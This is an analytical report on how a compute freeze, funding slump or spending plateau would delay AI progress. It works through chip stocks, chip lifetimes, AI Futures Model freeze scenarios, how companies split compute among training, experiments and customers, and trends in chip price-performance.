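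The leading developers were already increasing their share of the world's compute during the boom. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the total, and sustaining 4× growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Compute growth at the leading developers may therefore slow by about 2029 even without a slump, which makes the baseline uncertain.

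If the total stock of AI chips stopped growing, the five leaders could expand their fleets at most 2.6-fold, from 38% of the stock to all of it. At OpenAI's past rate of growth, that would take eight months. They would not get nearly that many chips, because the other uses earn money too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the recommendation systems at Google and Meta as probably very lucrative, and Google has little reason to shut down its own advertising business to rent chips to a rival.

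Ownership also affects who keeps the chips in a slump. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. A developer that could no longer pay its rent would lose its chips, but the owner could rent them to someone else. Chips changed hands in a similar way in 2026, though without a bankruptcy, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e. A financial crisis could therefore stop one developer and leave a competitor with more compute than before.

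### Why one run cannot use every chip

In an ordinary training run, each chip works on part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others many times a minute. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting, so developers have preferred to put as many chips as possible in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth in training compute primarily to larger supercomputers. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

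Most of the world's chips are much more scattered. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's data have about 4.4 million H100e between them, less than a tenth of the 53 million. (The same data give Colossus 2 only 1.1 million H100e, compared with 1.5 million on the institute's dashboard. With the lower figure, the trend would have reached the site's limit in the autumn of 2026.)

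The chips also come from different makers, with Nvidia supplying over 60% of the total and Google and Amazon most of the rest. Each maker's chips need their own software, so a run normally uses only one kind. Developers can link several sites, and some work tolerates slow connections. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and send back only their results. But the last row of the table above is an upper limit that no developer could approach, and a single site or a group of neighboring sites is a better guide to the largest possible run.

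If every run had to fit on one site, growth in training compute would already be falling below the trend of 5× per year. Capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3× growth per year, so developers can keep up with the trend only by lengthening their runs, linking sites or using their chips more efficiently.

### Flat spending still adds chips

So far we have assumed a fixed fleet, as in a compute freeze. In a spending plateau, companies keep buying chips at a constant rate, so the fleet still grows. Suppose purchases have doubled every year, with companies buying 100 chips this year, 50 last year, 25 the year before, and so on. They now have 200. If they keep buying 100 a year, they will have 300, 400 and 500 after one, two and three years, which is annual growth of 50%, 33% and 25%.

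More generally, if purchases have grown by a factor r each year and then stay flat for n years, the stock becomes

1 + n × (1 − 1/r)

times as large. The faster purchases grew before the plateau, the larger a year's purchases are relative to the existing stock. At the recent rate of 2.5× per year, the stock would grow by 60%, 38% and 27%. This leaves out better chips and the retirement of old ones.

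### How long do chips last?

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at probably three to six years, though Epoch AI calls the exact figures controversial. A chip may be retired because it breaks or because running it is no longer profitable, and either can happen before or after its owner's accounts show it as fully depreciated.

The accounting date is the most disputed. Companies spread the cost of a chip over an assumed lifetime, and in 2025 and 2026 critics argued that cloud companies were assuming too long a lifetime and therefore overstating their profits. If the critics are right, investors may become less willing to pay for new chips, but the existing chips would work as before.

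Hardware failures are frequent in a cluster of many thousands of chips. A single failure can interrupt the whole training run, which then restarts from its last saved state. This delays training but doesn't necessarily mean losing a chip, since operators can repair or replace many components.

Even heavy permanent chip losses would add little to the delay. If a tenth of all chips failed permanently each year without being replaced, 73% would remain after three years, a loss of 0.14 OOMs. If effective compute normally grows 1.18 OOMs per year, as in the simplest formulas, this loss would add about six weeks to the delay. Losing a fifth each year would add three months.

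**Becoming uneconomic.** A working chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or about $15,000 for each H100-equivalent it had on average during the year. Supplying the same rated compute with A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, takes about $1,800 of electricity a year. Rents would have to fall by almost 90% from that $15,000 level before electricity alone made A100s unprofitable, although with repairs, staff and the older chip's other weaknesses, a smaller fall would be enough.

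Owners have more reason to retire working chips when power is scarce. Replacing a data center's A100s with H100s that use the same total power would give it 1.8 times as much compute. But in a slump, fewer new chips would need the power and space, so owners would probably keep the old ones longer.

Demand for older chips has held up so far. Nvidia was still selling its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in late 2025, three years after the first deliveries. Prices per GPU-hour then rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But this evidence comes from a boom, and rents could fall far if customers disappeared as well as investors. Epoch AI also finds that, at past growth rates, older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of Nvidia's total installed compute about four years after their introduction. This is mainly because buyers add so much newer capacity,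 and they would add less in a slump.

Most of the installed chips are also new. If 2026 purchases reach 33 million H100e, seven-eighths of the total will be less than two years old at the end of that year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping all those chips would reduce the total by only 3%.

The table below starts from the 2026 estimate and shows how the fleet changes if spending then stays flat. In the cases where chips improve, each year's budget buys 1.5 times as much compute as the previous year's.

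| Installed compute at year-end (million H100e) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, better chips, six-year life | 53 | 103 | 178 | 289 |
| Flat spending, better chips, three-year life | 52 | 97 | 158 | 238 |
| Flat spending, same chips, six-year life | 53 | 87 | 120 | 152 |
| Flat spending, same chips, three-year life | 52 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute freeze | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
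| Purchases keep growing 2.5×, no retirements | 53 | 137 | 345 | 866 |

Chip lifetime matters less than one might expect from the debate about it. Halving it from six years to three reduces the 2029 fleet by 18% if chips keep improving and by a third if they don't. Even the worst plateau leaves almost twice as much compute as a freeze, but less than an eighth of what continued growth would have provided, so a plateau would still cause a substantial delay.

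### What a compute freeze does in the AI Futures Model

In 2026 Lifland ran the AI Futures Model with the much harsher assumption that training and experiment compute both stop growing. He used his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, which at the time put the Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Delay | Takeoff lasts |
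|---|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 2030 | None | 1.33 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 1 year | 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | About 9 years | Well over 5 years |

The result for 2027 is progress at about a quarter of its normal speed. Lifland reconstructed this with simpler arithmetic. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, and the freeze ends that part at once. The other half comes from better algorithms, whose progress averages about half its usual rate by the estimate in the previous section, so it contributes about a quarter of the normal total.

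A freeze at the start of 2029 causes a ninth of the delay of one at the start of 2027. The delay from a lasting slowdown is T(1/s − 1), where T is the time left in the baseline and 1/s is the slowdown factor. At the start of 2027, the Automated Coder is 3.2 years away and the slowdown factor is 3.75, so the delay is 8.8 years. At the start of 2029, it is 1.2 years away and the factor is 1.8, so the delay is one year. The later freeze reduces T by a factor of 2.7 and (1/s − 1) by a factor of 3.3.

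T is smaller because developers have had two more years of normal progress. They also keep the chips they bought in those years. At the model's growth rates, a company that stops in 2029 has perhaps six times as much experiment compute as one that stops in 2027.

The slowdown factor is smaller partly because algorithmic progress declines only gradually. By the calculation in the previous section, algorithmic progress averages nearly 80% of its old rate over the first two years. If algorithms supply half of all progress, this gives a slowdown factor of about 2.6, still well above the model's 1.8. Much of the difference is probably due to AI. In the model, AI does more of the coding by 2029 and can partly make up for the missing compute.

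The later freeze delays the Automated Coder by only a year but triples the time from there to superintelligence, so superintelligence arrives more than three years late. Lifland thinks this somewhat understates the slowdown, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better hardware. With the earlier freeze, superintelligence arrives at least 12 years late.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its baseline dates, so the calendar years in the table are out of date. The length of the delay should still depend on when the freeze starts. If the Automated Coder is now expected before 2030, the result of a freeze at the start of 2027 would be closer to that of the 2029 run. If it is expected later, the delay could exceed nine years. The results also come from a single set of parameters.

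A loss of funding would take effect later than a legal freeze. If investors withdrew at the start of 2027 but orders already placed kept compute growing for two more years, the 2029 run would be the better comparison, even if growth then stopped completely. If those orders sustained growth for only six months, the delay would be much closer to nine years than to one.

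## How would companies divide a limited fleet among training, experiments and customers?

In Lifland's compute freeze, training and experiment compute stop growing at the same time. But a company short of money can also move chips from one use to another. It could keep enlarging its training runs for a while by running fewer experiments, or protect its research by serving fewer customers. It could also use research chips to serve customers and pay its bills, which would slow research even if it kept all its chips.

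### How companies split their compute now

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Together, these estimates imply that at most 44% was left for customers. In 2025 customers got about half, so if the nine-to-one ratio held, OpenAI's split that year was roughly 50% customers, 45% experiments and 5% final training.

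Figures for other companies are scarcer. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) works out what a report would contain and illustrates it with invented figures. Modelers also have to assume a split. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of a company's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to customers.

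| Split | Customers | Capability research | Other uses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | At most 44% | At least 56% | Unknown | Estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% | Unknown | Estimate |
| Larsen and Dean | 19% | 66% | 15% | Invented example |
| Gan | 45% | 50% | 5% | Assumption |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Larsen and Dean count any computing that makes models more capable, including the coding agents a company runs for its own researchers. They also count customer usage that the company later trains on, which is 2% of compute in their example. The OpenAI rows may include safety research under experiments.

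How much compute a company could shift to customers in a shortage depends heavily on its starting split. With Larsen and Dean's split, a company could double the compute it sells to customers by giving up less than a third of its capability research. With OpenAI's 2025 split, doubling customer compute would leave none for research.

### Cash against competition

Customers pay for the compute that serves them, whereas research costs money now and may earn it back later. A company that can no longer raise money therefore has a strong reason to sell more of its capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic would face this pressure sooner than Google, because they rent nearly all their chips and have no income comparable to Google's advertising revenue to pay for research.

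Competition pushes the other way. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that every week a company holds back, rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Losing investors would especially hurt a company that is already short of money.

A comparison of countries gives a rough estimate of how much ground the company would lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading US developers' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months. A factor of 16 is four halvings, so each halving would set the company back about three months. A tenfold cut would set it back 11 months, close to the ten months that the simplest formula gave with algorithms improving 3× per year. The calculation relies on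 how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, and nobody has observed a leading company halve its research.

A company that favors customers for three months may not lose first place, and one with a clear lead could probably recover. In Gan's model, a rival country six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that stops improving its models completely. At the start, the rival gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer of them left to use as the gap closes. The one-year figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan built into the model, and rival companies in one country may be less than six months apart.

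No leading AI company has had to divide a shrinking budget, so there is little direct evidence about which pressure would prevail. The nearest case is the chip shortage of 2026. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes how it affected prices, product decisions, reliability and the choice of projects. Use of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, grew from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens (pieces of text) per minute in five months. Anthropic's service was available about 99% of the time, while much of the internet achieves 99.99%. Companies thus let customers bear part of the shortage. But investors were funding research generously at the time, so the episode is a poor guide to what companies would do without that funding.

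How a company divides its chips probably depends more on the cause of the shortage than on any general preference. If investors withdraw while customers keep paying, a company that rents its chips will have to favor customers. If customers leave, the company can use the chips that served them for research, provided it can still pay for them. A well-funded company might then do more research during a slump than before it.

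### A gain that works once

If a company's R&D compute stays fixed, raising the share used for final training from 10% to 40% makes its largest run four times as big. Training compute usually grows 5× per year, so that increase would otherwise have taken ten months. The company cannot do this again, because another fourfold increase would take 160% of its R&D compute.

The added chips come from experiments, which lose a third of their compute. The last column below uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that multiplying experiment compute by 10 multiplies research effort by 2.5.

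| Final training's share of R&D compute | Size of run | Equivalent growth at 5× per year | Experiment compute | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1× | None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 2× | 5 months | 89% | 95% |
| 40% | 4× | 10 months | 67% | 85% |
| 80% | 8× | 16 months | 22% | 55% |

In theory, raising training's share from 10% to 40% is well worth it. Effective compute rises by 0.60 OOMs at once. If algorithms normally improve 3× per year, a 15% drop in research effort initially slows progress by only 0.07 OOMs per year, and at that rate the loss would take more than eight years to cancel the gain. Even if algorithms improve 10× per year, it would take four years. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, with their value of 0.95 for λ/β, effective compute also ends up higher, at 2.7 times what it would have been under the old split.

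OpenAI's managers evidently disagreed, since they used nine times as much compute for experiments. The calculation leaves out that a larger model costs more to run for every customer, that companies need experiments to check that an expensive run will work, and that some of what counts as experiments may contribute directly to finished models. Training compute would increase fourfold, but the gain in capability would probably be smaller than the formula implies.

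A company could instead take the chips from customers. With OpenAI's approximate 2025 split, a training run four times larger would need another 15% of the fleet. Taking all of that from customers would cut their share from 50% to 35%, a loss of almost a third of the compute that earns revenue. Many of those chips would be too scattered for one large run, so they would be more useful for experiments.

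Postponing a large run is a milder choice because experiments can continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, for safety rather than financial reasons. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects it to make up for only some of the delay. If algorithms supply 41% of normal progress, as in the simplest formulas with 3× improvement per year, a six-week postponement delays capabilities by about three and a half weeks.

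### The square-root models

Most models of AI progress take the split as given. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, does calculate how compute divides between training and inference, but several models from November 2026 go further and separate customers, capability research and safety research. All are by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and they share one equation for the speed of progress:

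speed = φ × (x × K)^0.5

K is the company's fleet, x is the share it uses for capability research, and φ is how productive research is with the company's current best model. The exponent means quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. If the research share of a fixed fleet falls from 60% to 40%, research compute drops by a third, but progress slows by only 18%, because √(40/60) is about 0.82.

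*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the equation to calculate the length of takeoff, here the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, takeoff lasts 18 months and the fleet doubles every six months. The last column below shows the equation's results for a fleet that stops growing when takeoff begins.

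| Research share | Takeoff if the fleet keeps doubling | Takeoff with a fixed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 months | 29 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 40% | 19 months | 35 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 45 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 71 months |

Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays progress by four months with a growing fleet but by 13 months with a fixed one. A company that slows down while its fleet grows reaches the later stages with more chips, which make up for much of the smaller share. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a company that starts takeoff a year late. Because its fleet has quadrupled in the meantime, it can repeat the original path, month for month, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. With a fixed fleet, it would still need half. Shifting compute toward customers therefore causes a much longer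 delay during a compute freeze than during a boom.

The models also cover the choice between serving customers and doing research. In *Risk Ceilings*, the value of customer services depends on both the compute that serves customers and the quality of the model, so a company that sells more capacity now will have a worse model to sell later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where a regulator should find additional compute for safety research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and the better services they would bring, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. If finishing takeoff would improve services enough, the regulator should take the compute only from customers. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well. A company in a slump faces a similar choice, but it also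 needs revenue to pay its bills.

*Prizes* adds competition among three rival labs. Each chooses a research share, and arriving earlier improves its chance of commercial leadership. The labs get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. By the speed equation, the common rule corresponds to a research share below 0.1%. It is so low mainly because the labs would share the losses from a catastrophe, which is 75% likely at full speed in Gan's baseline.

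This is weak evidence that competition would protect research in a funding shortage. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would put 50% of their compute into research, and their payoff excludes revenue from customers. In the model, each lab has a stronger reason to race when there are more labs. If that also holds in a slump, bankruptcies among AI companies could reduce the pressure on the survivors to put research first.

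### Is the square root right?

Gan assumed the exponent of 0.5, which lies between two informal estimates. The AI Futures Project's figure for experiment compute corresponds to 0.40. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would be perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute, which corresponds to 0.70. Cutting the research share from 60% to 40% slows progress by 15% with an exponent of 0.40, 18% with 0.5 and 25% with 0.70.

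The choice of exponent hardly matters for such a modest shift, but it does for a large cut. If research compute fell tenfold, progress would be 2.5 times slower with an exponent of 0.40, 3.2 times slower with 0.5 and five times slower with 0.70. The researcher was also talking about having more compute, and losing it could have a different effect.

A more serious problem is that the square root probably understates the delay if a company keeps a new split for years, unless AI takes over much of the research. In Gan's equation, a company with fixed research compute keeps progressing at the same speed as long as φ stays the same, and in the calibration φ rises tenfold as AI improves. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. A company with less training compute also needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each further improvement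 is harder to find. The square root is still a reasonable guide to the immediate effect of a new split.

### What the reallocation proposals estimate

The AI Futures Project has proposed slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies use for capability research, and its proposals include estimates of the effect of a large, lasting change in the split. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an example that reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research from the Automated Coder onward, leaving 5% for capabilities. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which the group counts as equivalent to another 5% of compute for capabilities.

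The group expects most of the additional time to come at relatively low capability levels. In Gan's equation, too, cutting research's share of a growing fleet from 50% to 10% lengthens takeoff by ten months, more than nine of them in the first half of his capability scale. By the second half, the fleet is larger and better models make research faster. If a slump moved chips to customers in the same way, it would delay the early milestones of takeoff but add little time between the last ones, provided the fleet was still growing.

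Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would start sooner, capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Lowering the 66% in their example to 15% cuts capability compute by a factor of 4.4. Progress would then be 1.8 times slower with an exponent of 0.40, or 2.1 times slower with the square root. By the formula for a lasting slowdown, a 15% cap would cause that one-year delay if the intelligence explosion was otherwise 11 to 15 months away. If it was otherwise three years away, the delay would be about 2.4 to 3.3 years.

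## Would chips keep improving if AI companies bought fewer of them?

When spending plateaus, the compute companies add each year grows only if chips get better or cheaper. The calculations so far mostly assume that performance per dollar keeps growing by about 50% a year. This may be too optimistic, because AI companies' purchases pay for much of the research behind new chips. But suppliers who lose customers may cut prices, which would raise performance per dollar.

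### The current trend

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by 49% per year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

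Nearly all the improvement in performance per dollar came from new generations of chips. An H100 gave only 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, or about 8% per year, and some of that gain reflects inflation in other prices. Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, or 49% per year.

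The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If buyers moved from Nvidia to Google, measured price-performance would rise without any technical progress.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was only 30% per year. It used the launch prices of complete servers and did not weight chips by sales, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A rate of 40% per year is a reasonable middle value.

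### Where the gains come from

Epoch AI does not break down the 49% by cause, but other figures give a rough idea of how much each cause contributes and who else would pay for it.

| Source of improvement | Size of the gain | Main customers besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | At most about 11% per year from the next major process | Phones, PCs, game consoles |
| Chip design for AI | A large part of the rest | Few |
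| Shorter number formats | Up to 2× for each halving of length | Few |
| Memory | Bandwidth has doubled about every four years | Phones, PCs and servers for ordinary memory, few for the fastest kind |
| Packaging | Several chips in one package work as one | Some networking and other high-end chips |

The figure for transistors comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading AI chips. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its A14 process, due in 2028, will run 10–15% faster than the N2 process of late 2025 at the same power and fit almost 20% more transistors into the same area. Multiplying the two gives at most 1.38 times the performance per area in about three years, which is roughly a quarter of the 49% trend on a logarithmic scale. The gain per dollar will be smaller still, because factories for each new process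 cost more per wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut).

Most recent progress must therefore have come from elsewhere. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown 36% per year, and credits specialized design for AI as well as better manufacturing. Tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks, added further gains.

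Shorter number formats give developers a gain that the 49% doesn't include. But this gain will run out, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes only two halvings.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The speed at which chips can read their memory doubles every three to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Chips that spend much of their time waiting for data gain little from faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that counts memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents has grown much faster than compute, so price-performance for that work may be improving faster than the 49% suggests.

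Advanced packaging and the fastest memory depend most on AI demand. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI found that HBM and advanced packaging, rather than processors, limited AI-chip production in 2025. TSMC attributes the strong growth of its main packaging technology since 2023 to AI demand. The largest version in production in 2025 could hold about 3.5 times as much silicon as the largest possible single chip, and TSMC is developing one that could hold 9.5 times as much. Without AI customers, TSMC would have much less reason to develop larger versions.

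### Who pays for better chips?

TSMC could afford its research without revenue from AI chips. The *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts AI accelerators at a "high-teens percent" of the company's $122 billion in revenue for 2025. Without them, TSMC would still have had about $100 billion in revenue, more than its total for 2024. It spent $30 billion on research over five years, or $6 billion per year.

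AI's share has since grown. High-performance computing supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The 68% is an upper limit on AI's share, since the category includes PCs, tablets and game consoles. TSMC expects revenue from AI accelerators to grow by more than 50% per year between 2024 and 2029, about twice as fast as its total revenue. At those rates, AI accelerators would bring in almost half of TSMC's revenue by 2029, so a slump in AI chip purchases then would hurt the company much more than one in 2025.

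Even so, the other 32% of revenue comes to about $60 billion per year, ten times the average research budget. But that would not pay for TSMC's current construction program. TSMC plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the schedule for its new Arizona factories would depend on the market. TSMC would probably postpone factories long before it gave up on a new process.

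Nvidia depends almost completely on AI, with data centers supplying 93% of its revenue in the quarter to late October. That quarter, it had an operating profit of $77.5 billion after operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research, sales and administration. At its current gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), Nvidia could cover those expenses with about $12 billion of revenue, a tenth of that quarter's total. If prices also fell and the margin halved, it would need about a fifth. Nvidia could keep funding research through a very deep slump, though shareholders might want it to cut spending.

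The memory makers are in between. They sell to makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers, but SK Hynix, the leading supplier of HBM, said that HBM provided over 40% of its revenue from DRAM (standard working memory) in late 2024. Profits have since soared. Samsung forecast that its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers most recently rose by $111 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, which give the memory makers some protection for the next few years.

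### Does progress follow purchases or time?

Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. On this view, manufacturers learn by making things, so costs fall more slowly when demand is weaker. The alternative, often called Moore's law after the trend in chips, is that costs fall at a steady rate over time, regardless of how much people buy.

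For compute, Wright's law can be written as

performance per dollar ∝ X^b

where X is all the compute ever sold. In the hypothetical industry from earlier sections, X grows 2.5× per year and performance per dollar 1.5×, so b = ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.44. Each doubling of cumulative sales then raises performance per dollar by 36%. The table below compares the two laws, assuming that each year's chips reflect all sales up to the end of the previous year.

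| Yearly spending after year 0 | Performance per dollar after 3 years (time trend) | Performance per dollar after 3 years (Wright's law) | Installed compute (time trend) | Installed compute (Wright's law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 3.4× | 2.5× | 879 | 763 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 3.4× | 2.0× | 523 | 432 |

Even if spending halves, installed compute is only 17% lower under Wright's law than under the time trend. If effective compute normally grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude per year, that difference adds about four weeks to the delay. The effect is small because cumulative production keeps rising in a slump, and because companies buy many of the chips before the two projections diverge much. The choice between Wright's law and the time trend would matter far more in a ten-year slump.

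The table probably overstates the effect on transistors. TSMC made chips for 534 customers in 2025, and it gains experience with a new process from phone processors as well as AI chips. If X included all chips made with the same process, a fall in AI purchases would slow its growth much less. For HBM and advanced packaging, the narrower definition is more realistic.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart using past data, because Wright's law also predicts a steady decline in cost over time when production grows exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several such laws on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier data. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. Either law can give good forecasts while production keeps growing exponentially, but that growth stops in a slump.

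A better test needs a change in demand that falling costs did not cause. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used the Second World War, when the US government ordered huge quantities of military equipment for reasons unrelated to price. Their *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* attributes the decline in costs about equally to production experience and to a trend over time. If chip progress divides the same way, performance per dollar would rise 2.9× during a three-year spending plateau, between the 2.5× and 3.4× in the table. But this evidence comes from a surge in demand for ships, aircraft and similar goods, so it may not apply to a fall in demand for chips.

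### The rising cost of research

Neither law includes research budgets. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% per year for decades. According to Bloom and colleagues, keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 7% per year. (Jones is the economist whose law of idea production Whitfill and colleagues apply to algorithms.)

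Chip companies therefore need to increase research just to keep progress steady. If the same rate of decline applies to performance per dollar and research budgets stop growing, progress would slow from 49% to about 38% per year after three years. Slowing progress from 40% to 15% per year would require cutting research effort by almost 60%.

Nvidia's last slump suggests that it would be unlikely to cut research spending at first. When demand for graphics cards collapsed in 2022, its revenue for the fiscal year was flat at $27 billion, yet it raised research spending from $5.3 billion to $7.3 billion. It also released the H100 that year. But the slump was short, and growing sales to data centers supported the company. Nvidia has no comparable second business now.

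### How long before a research cut leads to worse chips?

TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and reach high-volume production. A14 is due in 2028 and two improved versions in 2029, so most of the research behind those processes is already done. If TSMC cut research at the start of 2027, the main effect on transistors would probably come after 2030. TSMC could still introduce A14 more slowly by postponing factories, but with fewer orders it would also need less capacity.

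The lag is shorter for chip design. TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years before production, which suggests that work on 2029 designs is starting about now. A cut in design research in 2027 would therefore affect the chips of 2029 or 2030. A supplier can also delay a finished chip. If Nvidia had a large unsold stock, it might delay launching a much better product, because the launch would make that stock worth less.

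The time trend is therefore a fair approximation of how the chips on sale would improve during a slump of two or three years. Chips could still improve more slowly than the trend after investment recovers, because later generations would have used the research missed during the slump.

### When weak demand makes chips cheaper

Profits make up a large part of what AI companies pay for chips. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so its prices were about four times its production costs. If competition for scarce customers pushed the margin down to 50% and costs stayed the same, prices would halve and each dollar would buy twice as many chips. Technical progress of 49% per year would take 1.7 years to produce the same gain.

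Nvidia's suppliers could cut prices too. TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter and thinks it can keep its long-term margin at 56% or more. If its costs stayed the same, a price cut of about 24% would bring its margin down to 56%. But much of TSMC's cost is for factories and equipment, so its cost per wafer rises when they are partly idle, and its margin could fall that far without any price cut.

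Margins are an imperfect measure of what buyers gain. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to rise to about $130 billion next quarter, with a margin of 71–72%. With revenue rising, that margin looks more like a result of costlier parts than of weak demand. Nvidia's margin also fell from 65% to 57% in the 2022 slump, but part of that drop came from writing off unsold stock.

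Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell 13% in two years, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Spending on AI was rising fast at the time, so the likely cause was newer chips rather than a glut. In a glut, suppliers can limit the fall in prices by producing less. For example, after memory prices collapsed in 2022, SK Hynix announced that it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half.

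A lower chip price is also a one-time gain, and it does not reduce the cost of buildings or power. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a data center, halving their price lets each dollar buy 1.4 times as much compute instead of twice as much.

The two effects can be compared over a three-year slump. Suppose compute per dollar would normally improve 40% per year but improves only 15% per year in the slump:

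- At 40% per year, it grows by a factor of 1.40³ = 2.7.
- At 15% per year, it grows by a factor of 1.15³ = 1.5.
- At 15% per year with chip prices halved, it grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.2.

If a developer spends the same on its largest training run in each case, slower chip progress leaves it with 45% less training compute. By the simplest formula, with algorithms improving 3× per year, this adds about two and a half months to the delay. If algorithms depend fully on compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it adds about four and a half months. Halving chip prices reduces these additional delays to about one month and two months.

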